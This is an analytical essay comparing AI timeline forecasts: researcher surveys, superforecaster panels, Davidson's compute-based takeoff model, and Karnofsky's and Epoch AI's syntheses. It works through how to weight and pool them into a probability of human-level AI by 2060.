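It also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. If half of the invited researchers had studied there, this group would make up about 42% of respondents, and correcting for this would make the average predicted date less than a year earlier.

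Unmeasurable differences between the people who replied and those who didn't could matter more. If those who didn't reply in 2023 would have given HLMI an average 45% chance by 2060, the figure for everyone would be about 47% instead of 56%. The survey therefore can't show whether most of the probability lies before or after 2060. But the overall figure would fall to 25% only if the people who didn't reply averaged about 20%, and nothing in the comparisons suggests so large a difference.

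The AI Impacts surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the published dates are later than they would be with a representative sample.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Even if everyone invited took part, a survey would show only what AI researchers think. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents have no special skill in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often predicted poorly. The average of many inaccurate guesses can still be accurate if the errors cancel out. But the wording of a question biases many answers in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias.

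The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes superforecasters, who know less about AI than the panel's experts but have better forecasting records. Their median is only three years earlier than the experts', so forecasting skill doesn't seem to change the prediction much. This is only a partial check on the experts' forecasts, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, and they may have relied on the experts' published opinions about AI.

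The researchers' answers also aren't fully consistent. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. That is three years later than their 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task. The dates don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions and human mathematicians haven't solved most of these problems either, but they don't look like one carefully considered forecast.

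Another reason for doubt is how much the dates have moved between surveys. The HLMI date moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, but in the 14 months to the 2023 survey it moved by 13 years, and the FAOL date moved by 48. AI Impacts had expanded the survey to more conferences, but this probably didn't cause the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

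ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, and surprising progress is a good reason to change a forecast. But the researchers hardly changed their forecasts for specific tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. These dates should have moved more if researchers had learned something definite from the new systems about what AI could soon do, so the large change in the HLMI date may partly reflect a change in mood.

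Forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) have changed more steadily over a longer period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reported median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023, people who were asked the question in the same form gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years. The date for a 90% chance therefore moved from about 2216 to 2123, but the newer median date for a 50% chance is still 2093.

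The surveys are also not completely independent of models like Davidson's. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. If they overrate computing, many of them may be making the same mistake as a forecaster who uses a compute-based model. But suspiciously many said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have stopped progress entirely, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

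### How experts' earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would progress on benchmarks, which test narrower tasks than the 2060 forecast covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

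The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 may already be too cautious as well. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 196 days, the average for METR's 50% horizon since 2019, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

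A more accurate set of forecasts comes from people who expected very fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their success is only weak evidence for earlier dates, because someone can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, without knowing how hard the last cognitive tasks will be to automate.

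The AI Impacts surveys contain forecasts closer to real work. Respondents estimated when tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. This standard resembles what Davidson means by "readily". In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that, by 2028, AI could build from scratch a website that takes payments and could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Two years before that date, AI agents can already run machine-learning experiments without help, so the second forecast seems likely to come true.

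The surveyed experts gave a 50% chance that by 2045 AI could routinely devise and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. That date now looks late, because in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs that software can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The model may not meet the full definition, which requires AI to choose its own theorems and work without human help.

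Progress towards other milestones has been less surprising. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference by 2042. In 2026, reviewers rejected both of the papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040, and robots can still do very little general repair work. The clearest errors in the forecasts so far are about mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so they are a poor guide to how wrong the forecast for electrical wiring might be.

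## How forecasters combine models with surveys

The Full Takeoff Model gives roughly a 70% chance of parity by 2060. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives 56% when the question is about tasks and 25% when it is about occupations. To reach a single probability, a forecaster has to decide how much to rely on a model of the mechanism, as Davidson does, and how much to defer to people who know the field.

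A model shows which developments should change the forecast. If chips stop improving, a modeller can lower one input and see how far the date moves. But the result can't reflect anything the modeller left out. Survey answers sometimes can, since a researcher may notice that a promising method has stopped producing gains long before anyone writes a paper about it. The survey records only the date she gives, though, so nobody can tell how long she thought about it or which of her assumptions to correct later.

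### Karnofsky's synthesis

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, combined models, a survey and historical arguments into his own forecast of transformative AI.

| Source, as Karnofsky reports it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 53% | about 80% |
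| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The 2060 figure for Bio Anchors comes from a straight line between his figures of 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100.

Karnofsky didn't say how much weight he gave each source. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that he do so. Its average of the three sources, using curves fitted to the figures for 2036 and 2100, gives about 39% by 2060, as does a simple average of the table's middle column. If the survey and Bio Anchors get equal weight, Karnofsky's 50% implies a weight of only about 5% for the priors. His figure for 2100 implies about 15%, so he evidently used judgement rather than a formula. The critique still considers his forecast reasonable.

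He gave the priors so little weight because he used them to decide how sceptical to be of early dates, not as a competing estimate. In his view, they show that the search for AI has been short and that investment is growing quickly, so success this century shouldn't be very surprising. That is defensible, but it means his 50% estimate depends almost entirely on Bio Anchors and the survey. From the survey, he used the question about tasks and mentioned only in passing that differently worded questions had produced much later dates.

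### Epoch AI's weights

For a literature review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI had eight staff members rate how much they trusted five models and, separately, five forecasts based on people's overall judgement, and it published the resulting weights.

| Forecast | Average weight within its group | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| Bio Anchors | 50% | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% |
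| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 16% | 8% |
| Count of major AI discoveries | 3% | 8% |
| Simulation of a scanned human brain | 3% | 25% |
| **Judgements** | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 40% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 17% | 60% |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% |

Combining the model-based forecasts gave a 27% probability by 2050, while combining the judgement-based forecasts gave 57%. Linear interpolation between the published points gives about 33% and 63% by 2060. The forecasts' targets range from transformative AI to passing a hard Turing test, so these figures aren't quite estimates of one event.

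Samotsvety, Metaculus and Cotra all gave higher odds than any of the models. Epoch AI suggests that people may be using information that no model includes, or may accept a model's reasoning but prefer inputs that imply faster progress.

The staff weighted the models very differently. One gave Bio Anchors 14% and another gave it 83%. Applying each person's weights to the 2050 figures produces results from 16% to 41%. Epoch AI warns that its results depend even more on the method of combination than on the weights. That may be true for the most distant dates, since some of the models' dates are later than 3000. For 2050, though, switching between the two usual methods changes the result by only about five percentage points.

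Staff gave the survey of 738 researchers less weight than Karnofsky's forecast alone. They had more confidence in people with forecasting track records, and some rated the survey's method poorly.

### How modellers adjust their own results

In the summary from Open Philanthropy, Davidson says that to reach his personal view, he "eye-ball adjusted" his model's results for the length of takeoff, because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and various delays in training and deploying AI.

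| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Model | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The median barely moves, but the range widens at both ends. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* warns that its probabilities aren't robust and will probably seem unreasonable in hindsight.

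This table covers takeoff rather than the date of parity, but a similar adjustment to the parity dates would lower the odds for 2060. Davidson's adjustment put his 80% point for takeoff about one and a half times as far from the median as before. If the model's parity dates after 2043 were stretched by the same factor, its 80% point would move from 2070 to about 2084, and the chance of parity by 2060 would fall from roughly 70% to 63%. This calculation is an illustration and not Davidson's own estimate.

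Lifland's adjustment at the AI Futures Project had a similar effect. It moved his median, apparently for the automated coder, by less than two years but delayed his 90% date by 23 years, which lowered his probability for 2060 from just under 90% to roughly 80%. Experience supported his caution. His group's previous model had predicted that AI would surpass every human coder in December 2028, while he had personally predicted 2030, which he later thought looked closer to the truth.

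Kokotajlo used the same model and kept its median, but widened the range in both directions. His intuition and some private information favoured earlier dates than the model gave, while general caution favoured later ones. He thought these roughly cancelled out.

Modellers can still leave too little room for surprises. In a discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, also titled *AI Timelines*, Erdil objected that Kokotajlo's forecast hardly allowed for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account.

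### Combining the 70% with the surveys

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds for a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). For two forecasts,

pooled odds = √(first odds × second odds)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

An average suits someone who thinks one of the forecasts is right but doesn't know which. Epoch AI therefore averaged the models, since each depends on assumptions that may prove false. It used the geometric mean to combine people's overall judgements, because each person may contribute useful information.

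*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. If two experts give 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. On resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean has been slightly more accurate, but giving recent forecasts more weight has helped about twice as much as changing the method.

The following calculation gives the Full Takeoff Model and the 2023 survey equal weight. It is illustrative, not a forecast.

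| Survey question combined with the model's 70% | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Every occupation (FAOL), 25% | 48% | 47% |

The choice of method changes the combined probability by less than one percentage point, while the choice of survey question changes it by about 16 points and determines whether parity by 2060 is more likely than not. Using the estimates for the 2024 survey, about 60% and a little over 30%, raises the combined probabilities to about 65% and 51%.

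Even with unequal weights, the result depends on which survey answer the forecaster uses. With the 2023 answer about tasks, the combined probability stays above 50% whatever weight the model gets. A forecaster who uses the answer about occupations must give the model more than 55% of the weight to get above 50%.

The method of combining forecasts matters more when one forecast is extreme. Davidson's model gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 0.4% for their stricter target. The simple average of the two is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 6%.

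### Forecasts of different events

The averages above also mix different targets. Taken literally, both survey targets are stricter than parity, so both survey figures are minimums for the probability of parity by 2060, apart from the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science. The 25% for FAOL therefore doesn't contradict the model's 70%.

On that reading, averaging either figure with 70% gives a result that is too low. But the gap between the two answers suggests that respondents didn't read the definitions that literally. A forecaster has to guess how respondents understood the questions before combining the figures, and that guess affects the result far more than the method of combining them.

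Karnofsky faced the same problem, because he was mainly interested in AI that could automate all the work needed to speed up science, and most of his sources required more than that. He noted that their probabilities should therefore be too low for his target, but didn't consider this a major issue. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* argues that it could be a major issue if AI can automate science much sooner than it can do everything else.

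### Counting the same evidence twice

A second forecast adds more to the first when the two are based on separate evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds and each finds different evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. After sharing it, they should both be at about 84%, because their odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4). If they had both read the same report instead, they should stay at 70%.

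Many AI forecasters have read the same reports. Karnofsky, Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Korinek all gave Davidson feedback on his report, so their later forecasts aren't fully independent checks on his. They didn't necessarily agree with him, and Erdil clearly disagreed. Most of the research behind Karnofsky's synthesis also came from Open Philanthropy, the organisation he helped run, although outside specialists reviewed much of it.

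Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* counts some evidence more than once. It lists Bio Anchors as a model and Cotra's personal forecast, which she based on the same framework, as a judgement. Karnofsky's forecast also has its own row, although he drew on Bio Anchors, semi-informative priors and a survey. Epoch AI keeps models and judgements separate, which limits the problem, but averaging the two groups would still count the shared evidence twice. A commenter on the review wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and assumed that Metaculus forecasters had already taken the models into account.

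The effect on the worked example could be large. Suppose the survey's respondents would have given HLMI a 42% chance by 2060 on their own, but they had read about Davidson's model and moved halfway towards its 70%, so they reported 56%. Averaging their reported 56% with the model's 70% gives 63%, while averaging their original 42% with the model's 70% gives 56%.

In practice, conference authors have probably moved much less than halfway. In 2016, before Bio Anchors or the Full Takeoff Model existed, AI Impacts' respondents already gave 2061 as their date for HLMI. Most of the thousands who answered later have probably never read either. The problem should be worse for Metaculus, superforecasters, and professional AI forecasters.

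### What a disagreement reveals

A forecaster can also treat a low survey figure as a warning that the model omits something important. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is missing a serious obstacle. She expects researchers to be as pessimistic as 25% by 2060 in 60% of the cases where the obstacle exists, and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Once she sees the 25%, her probability that something is missing rises to

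(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

If the obstacle would cut the chance of parity by 2060 from 70% to 40%, her forecast falls from 64% to 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster can adjust for a disagreement between two sources without settling halfway between them.

The actual survey is weaker evidence of an obstacle than this example assumes. Researchers from the same group gave 56% when the question asked about tasks. If the wording alone can produce the low figure, researchers would give it almost as often when the model is right as when it is wrong. The disagreement would be more informative if respondents named the obstacle. Kannegieter's objections about data and abstraction are more useful than thousands of unexplained dates because a modeller can investigate them.

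### Models, experts or neither

The AI Futures Project argues for relying more on models. It says that experts are nowhere near a consensus and that most haven't thought deeply about when AGI will arrive. With a model, critics can see the assumptions behind a forecast and change them. The group also thinks that extrapolating measured trends has historically worked better than intuition alone. It is impressed by early forecasters who compared computers with brains, such as Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

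Their record is weaker than it looks, because those two deadlines haven't passed and Hans Moravec, another of the group's examples, predicted human-level AI by 2010 before changing his date to 2040. Choosing a model also still means trusting somebody's judgement. Many inputs to the AI Futures Model are intuitive guesses, and when the group improved its model in 2025, the corrections changed its forecasts more than all the new evidence about AI had.

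Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers' familiarity with the field puts them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. They want forecasters to use surveys of researchers alongside trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists.

Karnofsky replies that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. He compares relying only on AI researchers to asking companies that develop solar panels, or extract oil, to forecast climate change. Researchers' opinions are also unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again in 2019, their combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave 2060 for human-level AI. Yet respondents in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than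 respondents in 2016 had. On other subjects, the way a question is asked can change answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which it changed college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival by nearly six orders of magnitude.

Some forecasters hardly defer to other experts. *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and says that other experts' opinions don't push this date much later. That is reasonable for a forecaster who already knows the arguments behind those opinions, but less so if the experts have seen problems they haven't written down.

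Past forecasts don't yet show whom to trust. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter doubts that Cotra's 2050 median has aged worse than Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but suggested in 2022 that simply scaling up ChatGPT probably wouldn't produce AGI. He either expected very fast progress or was sceptical of the method behind it, depending on which statement one picks.

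Karnofsky sympathetically describes a more thorough sceptic, who gives little weight to either models or surveys. This sceptic objects that AI forecasters are few and similar to one another, that they talk mostly among themselves, and that their charts may only make an exciting story about their own importance look more credible. The sceptic would prefer to wait for hundreds or thousands of specialists to criticise one another's work and reach a consensus, as climate scientists have.

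Karnofsky agrees that the field is small and insular, but thinks it would be a mistake to wait for it to mature. He argues that transformative AI could arrive first, and that publishing a forecast is a good way to attract critics who could refute it. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but not to prefer a probability of 70% to one of 40%.

A sceptic who rejects both sources still has to choose a number. They could use semi-informative priors, which give about 13% by 2060, but that figure also depends on Davidson's judgement about how often ambitious research succeeds.
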